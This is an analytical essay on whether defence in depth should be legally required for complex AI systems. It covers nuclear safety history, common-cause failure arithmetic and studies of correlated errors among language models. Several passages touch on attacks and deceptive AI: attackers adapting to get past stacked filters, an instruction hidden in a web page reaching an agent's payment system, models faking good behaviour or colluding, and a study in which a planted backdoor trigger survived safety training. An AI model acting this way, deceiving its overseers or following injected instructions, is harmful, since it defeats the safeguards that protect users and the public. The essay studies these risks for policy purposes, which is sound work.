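# Should layered safety be a legal requirement for complex AI systems?

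## What layered safety is, and how advice differs from a duty

Defence in depth means using several safeguards against a disaster, so that no single failure is enough to cause it. Regulators of nuclear power, chemical plants and aircraft enforce versions of this principle. AI developers have also adopted it, mostly by choice or on official advice. Whether governments should require them to do so is an open question.

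In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each could not rule out that a new model of theirs would help someone make a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that all three responded with tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. They took these precautions under safety policies they had written themselves.

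Suppose another developer has a model with the same dangerous knowledge and has put all its effort into one safeguard, a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks anything a weapon-maker could use. The filter does very well in tests. May a government order the company to add a second safeguard? The developer could reasonably say that the money would do more good if spent on a better filter. An official could answer that tests find only the failures that testers think to look for. Developers' own figures, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce, give the official some support. For models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers with ten tries got past a model's safeguards about half the time. Those figures do not show how much a second layer would have helped, which would depend on the kind of layer.

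### Layers, redundancy and independence

A layer is one safeguard, technical or human, that can prevent or limit harm by itself. Redundancy means having more than one safeguard for the same job. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains redundancy with the example of a ship. A ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one, however much effort the builder puts into that one engine. Diversity means making the redundant safeguards different in kind. If some of the ship's engines are diesel and others run on nuclear steam, it is even less likely to lose all power.

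To see why diversity helps, suppose all four engines are diesels drawing on one tank that has water in it. They all stop within the same hour. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical equipment, defines it as the failure, from a single cause, of items that would otherwise be considered independent, and adds that this possibility makes redundancy less effective. Nuclear steam engines would keep the ship moving despite the bad fuel, but a flooded engine room would stop engines of both types. Layers are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely, and diversity does not guarantee this.

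Safety engineers mainly want the layers to be independent. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary (IAEA, 2022) calls the independent effectiveness of each level "a necessary element of defence in depth". It lists common causes of failure such as design flaws, manufacturing defects, maintenance errors, natural events and failures that spread from elsewhere in the plant.

The developer with one filter could add a second, built from the same model and trained on the same examples. That would add redundancy but hardly any diversity, since a disguised request that gets past one filter would probably get past the other. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which safety techniques that always fail together protect no better than one of them alone. A check on the customer's identity would add more diversity, because it does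 not depend on how the customer words a request.

Safety layers are hard to count. Drouin and colleagues found that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own documents define defence in depth inconsistently. The agency's strategic plan describes successive measures that compensate for a malfunction, while its glossary describes independent and redundant layers. Drouin and colleagues leave open whether a safety system with several parallel sets of equipment counts as one layer or several, and they found almost no guidance on how to judge whether a facility has enough layers. An AI developer would face the same problem with an input filter and an output filter that both run on one underlying model. This vagueness does little harm in advice, but under a legal duty someone would have to decide how many layers a system has.

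### From trenches to reactors

Layered safety began as a military idea. An army that holds several lines, one behind another, can delay an attacker who might break through a single strong line. In the NRC's *Defense in Depth*, agency historian Thomas Wellock traces that name to the French and German trench systems of the First World War. Manhattan Project safety planners later spoke of "lines of defense" at the plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington. They relied on trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a backup to the backup shutdown system. This "last ditch" device would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators.

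With civilian reactors, safety analysis had to account for harm to the public. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated nuclear power before the NRC, published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called by its report number, WASH-740. The study estimated the effects of the worst accident at a hypothetical reactor. Time magazine later gave the totals as 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and about $7 billion of property damage.

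The study rated such a catastrophe extremely unlikely. According to the study, even if the reactor core were lost, the public would be in no danger unless the reactor vessel and the containment shell around it also failed. In a passage that Drouin and colleagues quote, the AEC already described layered safety as an obligation: "we will require multiple lines of defense". Wellock finds the first apparent use of the modern term slightly later, in 1958, at Hanford's plutonium extraction works. In 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

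### Layers that prevent and layers that limit

A containment shell limits the harm to the public if a reactor core melts, but it doesn't stop the core from melting. In 1967, Clifford Beck, a senior Atomic Energy Commission official, told Congress about this difference between systems that keep a mishap from growing into an accident and "consequences-limiting" systems that hold in the radioactive material.

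AI safeguards divide in a similar way. The table follows one danger, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Safeguard | What it does in this case | Prevents or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer removes dangerous material from the training data, or trains the model to refuse | Prevents |
| Access limits | Only users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked can use the model for advanced biology | Prevents |
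| Input filter | Software blocks a dangerous request before the model processes it | Prevents |
| Output filter | Software blocks a dangerous answer before the user sees it | Prevents |
| Human approval | A person must agree before an AI agent orders laboratory materials | Prevents |
| Monitoring | Staff or software notice a suspicious pattern across many requests | Both, depending on how early |
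| Shutdown | The developer closes the account or withdraws the model | Limits |
| Incident response | The developer alerts the authorities and repairs the weakness | Limits |

Whether a layer prevents harm or limits it depends on which event one takes as the harm. An output filter limits the effect of a failed refusal, and it also prevents the user from getting the recipe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes layers outside the AI company, such as controls on the reagents that a biological attack would need.

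Some developers cannot use every layer. If a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it answers) for anyone to download, it cannot filter, monitor or shut down the copies. Its main remaining safeguards are those it built in during training, which can be fragile. Bengio and colleagues cite research on "unlearning", a way of making models resist harmful modification, in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed the protection. Filtering the original training data seems to be more durable. A legal duty to install two independent layers would therefore burden a company that releases its weights much more than one that keeps them private.

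### The ladder from advice to duty

Governments can press for layers with very different degrees of force, and the developer with one good filter would fare differently at each.

Many official texts on AI risk are recommendations, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) class the framework as non-binding. A developer that ignores such advice faces no official penalty.

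A voluntary commitment adds a promise to the advice. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. A company that breaks such a promise risks its reputation only if somebody notices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders have done little to assess whether companies follow their frameworks, no standardised external audits exist, and a study of earlier commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. Companies choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the code exists to help them comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign.

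The next step is a duty to publish a safety plan. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. Under a law of this type, the state can penalise a developer that fails to publish. But a developer that publishes an honest plan with a single filter complies with a duty only to publish. Embarrassment might push it to add a second layer, but the duty doesn't require one.

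Two stronger kinds of rule apply to the safeguards themselves. The NRC's *Performance-based regulation* describes rules that set measurable outcomes and leave the means to the operator. Prescriptive rules give operators detailed direction instead, as Kadambi (2002) explains in guidance for the agency's staff. American radiation rules, for example, limit the dose a worker may receive and let each operator decide how to stay below the limit. The NRC notes that a prescriptive version might have fixed how long workers could spend in particular areas and when they must wear respirators. An operator would then break the rule if a respirator was missing, even if nobody received any dose, whereas it breaks a dose limit only when a worker receives too much radiation, however good the equipment. In either case the regulator can use enforcement, which the IAEA defines as sanctions meant to correct non-compliance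 and, where appropriate, to penalise it.

Suppose a performance-based rule allowed no more than one dangerous request in a million to succeed. A developer whose only filter met that limit would comply without adding a second layer. A prescriptive rule that required an input filter, an output filter and identity checks would put the same developer in breach on the day it took effect, even if its one filter were the best in the industry.

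For performance-based rules, the NRC also looks for cases in which missing the target, while undesirable, does not in itself create an immediate safety concern. A worker slightly over the dose limit meets that condition, but a working recipe for a pathogen in the wrong hands does not, because by then it would be too late for the regulator to act. To use a performance-based rule for this kind of risk, the regulator would need to measure something well before the harm, such as results from staged attacks.

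A duty to have layers need not name the devices, however. An American standard for handling nuclear material contains a "double-contingency principle", which Drouin and colleagues compare to defence in depth. Designers should arrange a process so that an accidental chain reaction would take "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions". The principle covers how the protection is structured and lets the designer choose the equipment. An AI version might require that no single failure can release a dangerous capability. The developer with one filter would then have to add another protection, but could choose which. The nuclear standard uses the word "should", which on its own is advice. The principle would become a requirement if "should" were changed to "must" and a regulator could impose sanctions.

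### What makes a system highly complex

The proposal concerns high-complexity AI systems, whose parts, tools, users and surroundings interact in ways their makers cannot fully foresee. A mandate for every chatbot would be hard to defend. The sociologist Charles Perrow described complex systems more exactly in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He looked for two properties, and the essay *When accidents are normal* reproduces his definitions of both.

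The first is interactive complexity: components affect one another "outside the normal production sequence, either by design or not by design". *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a note that applies the theory to aviation, locates this complexity in the interfaces between parts, which means that an accident can happen without any one part being to blame. The second is tight coupling, where there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". Time is a large part of it. As a summary of the book by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, explains, a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain period once it has begun. By that test many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals are tightly coupled as well. Nuclear power is the standard example of a system with both properties, and Perrow built the book around the near disaster at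 Three Mile Island. Complexity produces the surprise, and tight coupling leaves the operators no time to work out what is happening. (Perrow doubted that extra safeguards cure this, since they are extra parts.)

A model that drafts letters for a person to read and post scores low on both counts, while an AI agent that reads email, browses the web and makes payments scores high. An instruction hidden in a web page could reach the payment system by a route that no designer planned, and the money could be gone in seconds. A layer of human approval before each payment adds a check and also makes the system less tightly coupled, because payments no longer go through immediately.

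Kolt and colleagues argue that AI in general has the features of a complex system. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models also began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Because many products run on the same few underlying models, a defect in one model can appear in all the products built on it at once, a common-cause failure across a market. But they expect less severe risks from AI that operates in closed settings with few connections. On that view, whether a model is complex depends on what people have connected it to, so a regulator would have to look at those connections.

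No AI law uses "high complexity" as a category. Legislators instead use proxies that officials can check, such as the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, or the field of use, as in South Korea's rules for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. These are easier to establish than interaction and coupling, but any of them can misclassify a system. A compute threshold would cover an enormous model that answers questions in a sealed laboratory, but could miss a smaller one that controls a wastewater plant. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a malfunction at such a plant, which could harm both human health and marine life. A rule based on field of use would cover the plant's system, but might miss a general-purpose agent that its owner has not assigned to any field.

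## How layers multiply protection, and how shared weaknesses undo it

Suppose the developer with one filter adds a second. How much safer the system becomes depends on how often each filter fails and whether both fail on the same requests.

A layer's miss rate is the share of dangerous requests it lets through. If any one layer can stop a request, harm follows only when every layer misses it. For two layers, the chance of that is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the chance that the second misses a request the first has already missed. If the layers are independent, the second number is just the second layer's miss rate. Each further independent layer multiplies the result by its own miss rate, so two independent layers that each miss 10% of dangerous requests together miss 1%, and three miss 0.1%.

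Dung and Mai use this product rule to show how much layering could reduce risk. A single safety technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a chance of one in ten billion. Together they are a hundred million times less likely to fail than the single technique, even though each one fails ten times as often. But if the ten always fail together, the chance of disaster is 10%, which is worse than with the single technique. A developer who wants a better filter and an official who wants a second one disagree mostly about where a real system falls between those two results.

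### A shared cause sets a floor

Reliability engineers have a simple way to describe the ground in between, the beta-factor model. It assumes that each layer has the same miss rate p and splits that rate in two. A share β of the misses comes from a cause that defeats every layer at once, like the watery fuel in the tank that all the ship's engines draw on. The remaining share, 1 − β, comes from causes private to each layer, and those misses are independent. With n layers, the chance that all of them miss is then approximately

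βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the shared cause. The second is the product rule applied to what is left. (The sum counts twice the rare cases in which both things happen, which matters very little at these sizes.)

With p = 10% and β = 0.2, the shared cause makes every layer miss the same 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of dangerous requests, and each layer misses a further 8% for its own reasons. Two layers together miss 0.02 + 0.08² = 2.64%, more than two and a half times the 1% given by the product rule. A third layer lowers the total to 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.05%. The table gives the combined miss rate for other cases, all with layers that each miss 10%.

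| Number of layers | β = 0 (independent) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 1 (always fail together) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 2.64% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 2.05% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 2.00% | 10% |

With more layers, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays the same, so the combined miss rate can never fall below βp, which here is 2%. The second layer was well worth having, since it cut misses by almost three quarters. The third lowered the miss rate by only about half a percentage point, and the fourth by almost nothing.

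A bare count of layers is therefore a poor legal test. A law that required three layers would allow the system that misses 2.05% but prohibit a two-layer system with β = 0.1, which misses 1.81%, and a single filter that misses only 1%. A developer could also comply by adding copies of its existing filter, for which β is close to 1. Counting is easy, though, and the result is hard to dispute. An official can count filters in an afternoon, but nobody can determine β from a diagram of the system.

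The model makes the crude assumption that the shared cause affects every layer, including any the developer adds later. This matters for the law because a new layer helps much more if it doesn't share the existing layers' weakness. Suppose the developer adds an identity check that also misses 10% but doesn't share the filters' weakness. The two filters still miss 2.64% between them, and the check would miss a tenth of those, leaving 0.26%. A third filter of the same kind would have left 2.05%.

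A regulator can test whether weak layers fail independently. If testers send 10,000 dangerous requests through two filters that each miss 10%, they should see about 100 joint misses if the filters are independent and about 264 if β is 0.2, a difference that is easy to detect. For very good layers, the tests become impossibly long. Two independent layers that each miss one request in 100,000 would both miss one in ten billion, and testers would need tens of billions of requests to confirm that rate. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak for engineers to treat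 it as an axiom. A developer who multiplies several tiny failure rates to reach an even smaller one is therefore relying on an assumption that nobody has tested or could test.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Software engineers hoped the teams would make unrelated mistakes, because then the majority would nearly always be right. By the mid-1980s Airbus was running two separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of its A310, and some advocates argued that each version could be less reliable and less tested because the vote would make up for it.

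The classic test of the idea is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each followed the same specification to write a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million.

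Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and on two tests, eight did. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 tests. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, when anything above 2.33 would have been enough.

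The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been tested and corrected in an earlier experiment. They also did not blame training at the same university, because their preliminary analysis found all the common faults at both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others. One explanation they offered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so programmers working independently make mistakes in the same places.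 Another is that ordinary testing removes the mistakes unique to one program and leaves the shared ones. If so, layers that are tested separately and then combined may still have faults in common.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote and answer Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method at UCLA, and three of his former students. The critics complained of a "casual programming process", thin testing, and a problem too small to allow real diversity. They pointed to their own later experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 that the teams removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, and that the UCLA team had never tested whether failures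 coincided. They added that the 64-page UCLA specification fixed so much of the design that the programs could hardly differ.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of their critics, examined 20 programs from four universities in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, it reached the same conclusion as they had. But their own figures show that the critics were right to see some value in the method. Their average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while three programs voting together failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the three would have failed on about one. Redundancy therefore cut failures more than fifteenfold, but the product rule would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor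 of about 40. Knight and Leveson argued only that engineers shouldn't rely on the method for extreme reliability calculated by assuming independence, not that they should abandon it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI systems that write software. They combined five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200-test entry exam. Of those 48, 27 never failed in the million-test campaign. The others, as before, failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, where independence predicted 115. In the most common fault, programs that had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size calculated the circle that passes through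 all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in different programming languages and in programs written by agents from different companies.

Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and the worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. The failure count was also 419 at both the 95th and 99th percentiles of all possible trios. The most likely reason is that two of the three programs shared a fault and outvoted the third whenever that fault made them fail, which would be an example of the floor βp in real data.

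### Alignment techniques that fail in the same conditions

AI developers stack safety techniques as well as programs, and Dung and Mai asked in October 2025 how far those techniques share weaknesses. They looked at ways of training or designing a model so that it behaves well in the first place, leaving out filters and monitoring. For each of seven techniques they judged whether seven conditions would give it a non-negligible chance of failing:

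- Developers are unwilling to pay for safety, in money or in lost performance.
- AI abilities grow extremely far, or in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on some narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly, as in the insecure-code experiment.
- Judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training carries over badly to new situations.

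| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another model does the rating, guided by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
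| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the result | 2 (the text suggests 4) |

The first three techniques fit most easily into the way companies train models now, and they have almost the same weaknesses. Learning from AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six. Learning from human feedback has all of these except collusion, which doesn't apply because people do the rating. All three methods adjust a model that already has most of its abilities, and all three need a supervisor who can tell a good answer from a bad one. A developer that used all three could truthfully report three techniques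 to a regulator that counts them. By this analysis, however, the combination would give little protection against a model that had learned to fake good behaviour, because such faking threatens all three at once.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. The only weakness that Dung and Mai definitely assign to both is that good behaviour may generalise badly, a problem that affects every technique on the list except Scientist AI. It is unclear whether developers could combine the two in practice, since nobody had yet built debate into a leading general-purpose model.

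Dung and Mai rightly call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". The scores are judgements rather than measurements, another reader could define the seven conditions differently, and the table and discussion disagree about iterated amplification. Two ticks in the same column also don't imply a β of 1, because two techniques can share a weakness and still fail on different occasions. The analysis is useful for showing where to look for shared weaknesses, and at least one experimental result also suggests that safety techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite 2024 work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model and found that three standard kinds of safety training could together be insufficient to remove it.

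### How often different models make the same mistake

Shared errors are easier to measure in AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so models may be making more similar mistakes as they improve.

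Other tasks give similar results. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

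A regulator needs to know how often two safety filters are wrong at once, and none of this quite shows that. Which wrong answer they would choose hardly matters, because a filter mostly gives one of two answers, allow or block.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges by dividing the number of judges by one plus the correlation times the number of other judges. For the nine models, that gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. At that correlation, five judges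 already provide nearly as much information as two independent ones, and no number of judges can provide more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority of the nine was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

It would be easy to read this as proof that extra layers are a waste of money, and that would be a mistake. Kohli's judges vote, and a single correct judge loses to eight wrong ones. Safety layers usually work by veto, so that one filter which recognises a dangerous request can block it whatever the others do. Under a veto, the figure to look at is how often every judge was wrong, and that happened on 51 of the 1,000 items, or 5.1%. The best single judge was wrong on 28%. If one correct judge had been enough, the panel would have cut misses to less than a fifth. The Colombian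 test has the same shape: a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. (A veto also lets any one judge block something harmless, so the gain comes with more wrongly blocked requests.)

The product rule, which multiplies the nine error rates, predicts a joint failure on about one item in 25,000. The actual rate was one in 20. The layers after the first were still valuable, but a safety case built on the product rule would have overstated their value more than a thousandfold.

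Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such a floor among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed 17 of 330 competition-level mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On programming tasks the rate was 7.9%. No scheme that picks among these models' answers, whether by vote or by choosing the best model for each question, could solve the problems that every model got wrong.

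Chen's more awkward finding for regulators is that the usual check for overlap, which compares models two at a time, underestimated how often they all fail together. From the correlations between every pair, Chen calculated that all 67 models should fail together on about 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the real rate. Even in principle, pairwise tests cannot establish how often all the layers in a system will fail together. Suppose three layers each fail half the time, and the first two are independent. In one design, the third fails whenever the first two both fail or both work. In another, it fails whenever exactly one of them fails. Any two layers are independent in either design, but all three fail together a quarter of the time in the first design and never in the second. A regulator who relied on proof that each pair of layers is independent could not tell the two designs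 apart.

### What a second AI check adds

The developer with one filter is likely to build its second layer from another language model, and may reasonably choose one from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, come closest to testing that choice. They had pairs drawn from 15 openly downloadable models judge the same true and false claims, and recorded how often both accepted a false one. That is the equivalent of a dangerous request getting past two filters. For two checkers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the joint miss rate is exactly

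p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the product rule and the second is the price of overlap. If one checker misses 10% and the other 5%, the joint rate is 0.5% when their errors are independent and can rise to 5% when every miss of the better checker is also a miss of the worse one. The same pair of test scores is compatible with a tenfold difference in protection.

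Gorbett and colleagues then compared pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families. When they read the models' verdicts from internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that got past both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second reading method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse, 8.9% against 8.4%. Mixing families made little difference because, according to the formula, overlap accounted for only about half of the joint misses, and the rest depended on how accurate each checker was. Joint miss rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing a good partner mattered far more than choosing one from another family. A rule that required the second filter to come from another company's model might therefore deliver almost none of the benefit expected from diversity.

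Evidence from programming supports diversity slightly more. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 problems, then combined the solutions by vote in groups of three or five. Voting across different models achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% to 27% when all the solutions came from one model. Changing the model's prompt made hardly any difference, which suggests that two filters built from one model with different prompts work almost like a single filter. But even the strongest pairing of models was less reliable (0.97) than the strongest single model (0.98).

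That last result supports the developer who would rather improve its one filter, but less than it seems to, because these programs voted, whereas a filter can veto. A second layer with a veto can't raise the miss rate, and the overlap in all these experiments was well short of total. The official is right that a second check usually catches something, but a weak one built like the first may catch very little, and the developer is right that the money and computing power might do more good elsewhere. All of this evidence comes from language models checking the same sort of thing as other language models, so it doesn't directly apply to identity checks, human approval or account closures.

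### Why an attacker breaks the arithmetic

Every calculation so far has treated failures as accidents. A miss rate of 10% is an average over some set of test requests, and the product rule applies if requests arrive as if drawn at random from that set. Someone who wants a weapon recipe instead looks for the requests that every layer misses, however rare they are, and uses those. On the ship, accidental damage might hit any engine, while a saboteur would target the shared fuel tank. The attacker's choice is a common cause of failure because it makes layers fail together that would have failed independently under ordinary use.

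AI systems are most likely to fail together on the requests an attacker has most reason to try. When Nogueira and colleagues looked only at edge cases, inputs at the limits of what a program has to handle, the share of solution pairs that failed together more often than chance would predict rose from 66% to 72%. Those inputs came from testers, and someone looking for shared failures would presumably find more.

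Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, even if the attacker's methods don't improve. If two layers together miss 1% of requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With the 2.64% miss rate from the earlier example, the chance is 93%. In developers' own results, attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time, which would imply a combined miss rate of about 7% per try if the tries were independent. But real attackers learn from each refusal, so their tries are not independent. Attackers who adapt in this way have defeated both single and stacked safeguards.

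So a developer can't establish protection against misuse by measuring each layer on a fixed set of requests and multiplying the miss rates. Testers have to attack all the layers together and be free to adjust as they go. It also follows that some of the most useful layers don't filter requests. Suppose monitoring staff close an account after five suspicious requests. Each request is as likely to get through as before, but at a combined miss rate of 2.64%, the attacker's chance of a success falls from 93% in a hundred random tries to about 12% in five. The benefit lasts only as long as the attacker can't open another account, which is a reason to pair account closure with an identity check.

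## What could justify making layers compulsory

Layers can make a system much safer, but developers can see that as well as officials can, and may add a second filter without being required to. Anyone arguing for a requirement has to show that advice alone would leave too few safeguards in place. They also have to show why the law should require layers rather than set a safety target, make developers pay for the harm they cause, or keep the most dangerous models off the market. Most of the usual arguments for a mandate support one of these claims but give little support to the other.

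### Harm that nobody can undo

Nobody can undo the spread of a pathogen the way a software company can correct a faulty bill. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) notes that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same chance of a house fire does not. The first risk amounts to a thousand deaths on average. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) states the general principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention.

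Critics call this reasoning "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger can extract any sum by threatening a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the money. If tiny probabilities count, the principle could prohibit almost anything for which somebody can name a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Those probabilities are expert judgements, which weakens the reply, although risk managers often have nothing better and doing nothing is also a choice. A better reply is that a duty to add layers doesn't prohibit anything. The developer can still release the model once it has paid for a second safeguard, so justifying the duty takes much less evidence than justifying a ban.

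Severity also affects when to act. Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for strong intervention in a complex system can weaken with time, even as knowledge improves. Lockdowns and border closures do the most good before a disease has spread, when officials know the least about it. A law that only punished developers after a catastrophe would likewise come too late. But severity doesn't show that the precaution should be layered. A ban would also prevent the harm, and so would a single filter if anyone could be sure it was good enough.

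### When the safety rating is wrong

Nuclear regulators have justified layers mainly by pointing to uncertainty about how a system fails. The NRC's *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History* lists twelve reasons reactors need defence in depth, from documents dating back to the 1950s, and eleven of them concern uncertainty or gaps in knowledge. AI developers have larger gaps in their knowledge. Anthropic (2026) explained in February, when it revised its safety policy, that its models pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low. The tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish.

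This kind of doubt is a reason for layers in particular, and Ord and colleagues provide the mathematics. A safety assessment gives the probability of a disaster if its own argument is sound. The probability that people actually face is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the argument. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the real probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

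Now suppose testers rate the developer's only filter at one failure in 1,000 dangerous requests. There is a 10% chance that they are wrong and that the filter really fails once in ten. The expected failure rate is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

which is about eleven times the rating. An independent second layer that misses 10% of what reaches it brings the rate down to 0.00109, close to what the developer thought it had in the first place. The table compares this with other ways of spending the money.

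| What the developer does | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0109 |
| Improves the filter's rating to 1 in 10,000, with the same 10% chance that it really fails once in ten | 0.0101 |
| Tests more, and halves the chance that the rating is wrong | 0.0060 |
| Adds an independent second layer that misses 10% | 0.0011 |
| Adds a second layer that misses 10% if the first rating is right, but 50% if it is wrong | 0.0051 |

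A tenfold improvement in the filter's rating hardly helps, because the improvement matters only if the rating is right. To match the independent second layer by testing alone, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a wrong rating from one in ten to about one in 1,100. If both layers are vulnerable to the same mistake, for example because the testers tried the same narrow set of attacks on each, the second layer removes only about half of the risk (last row).

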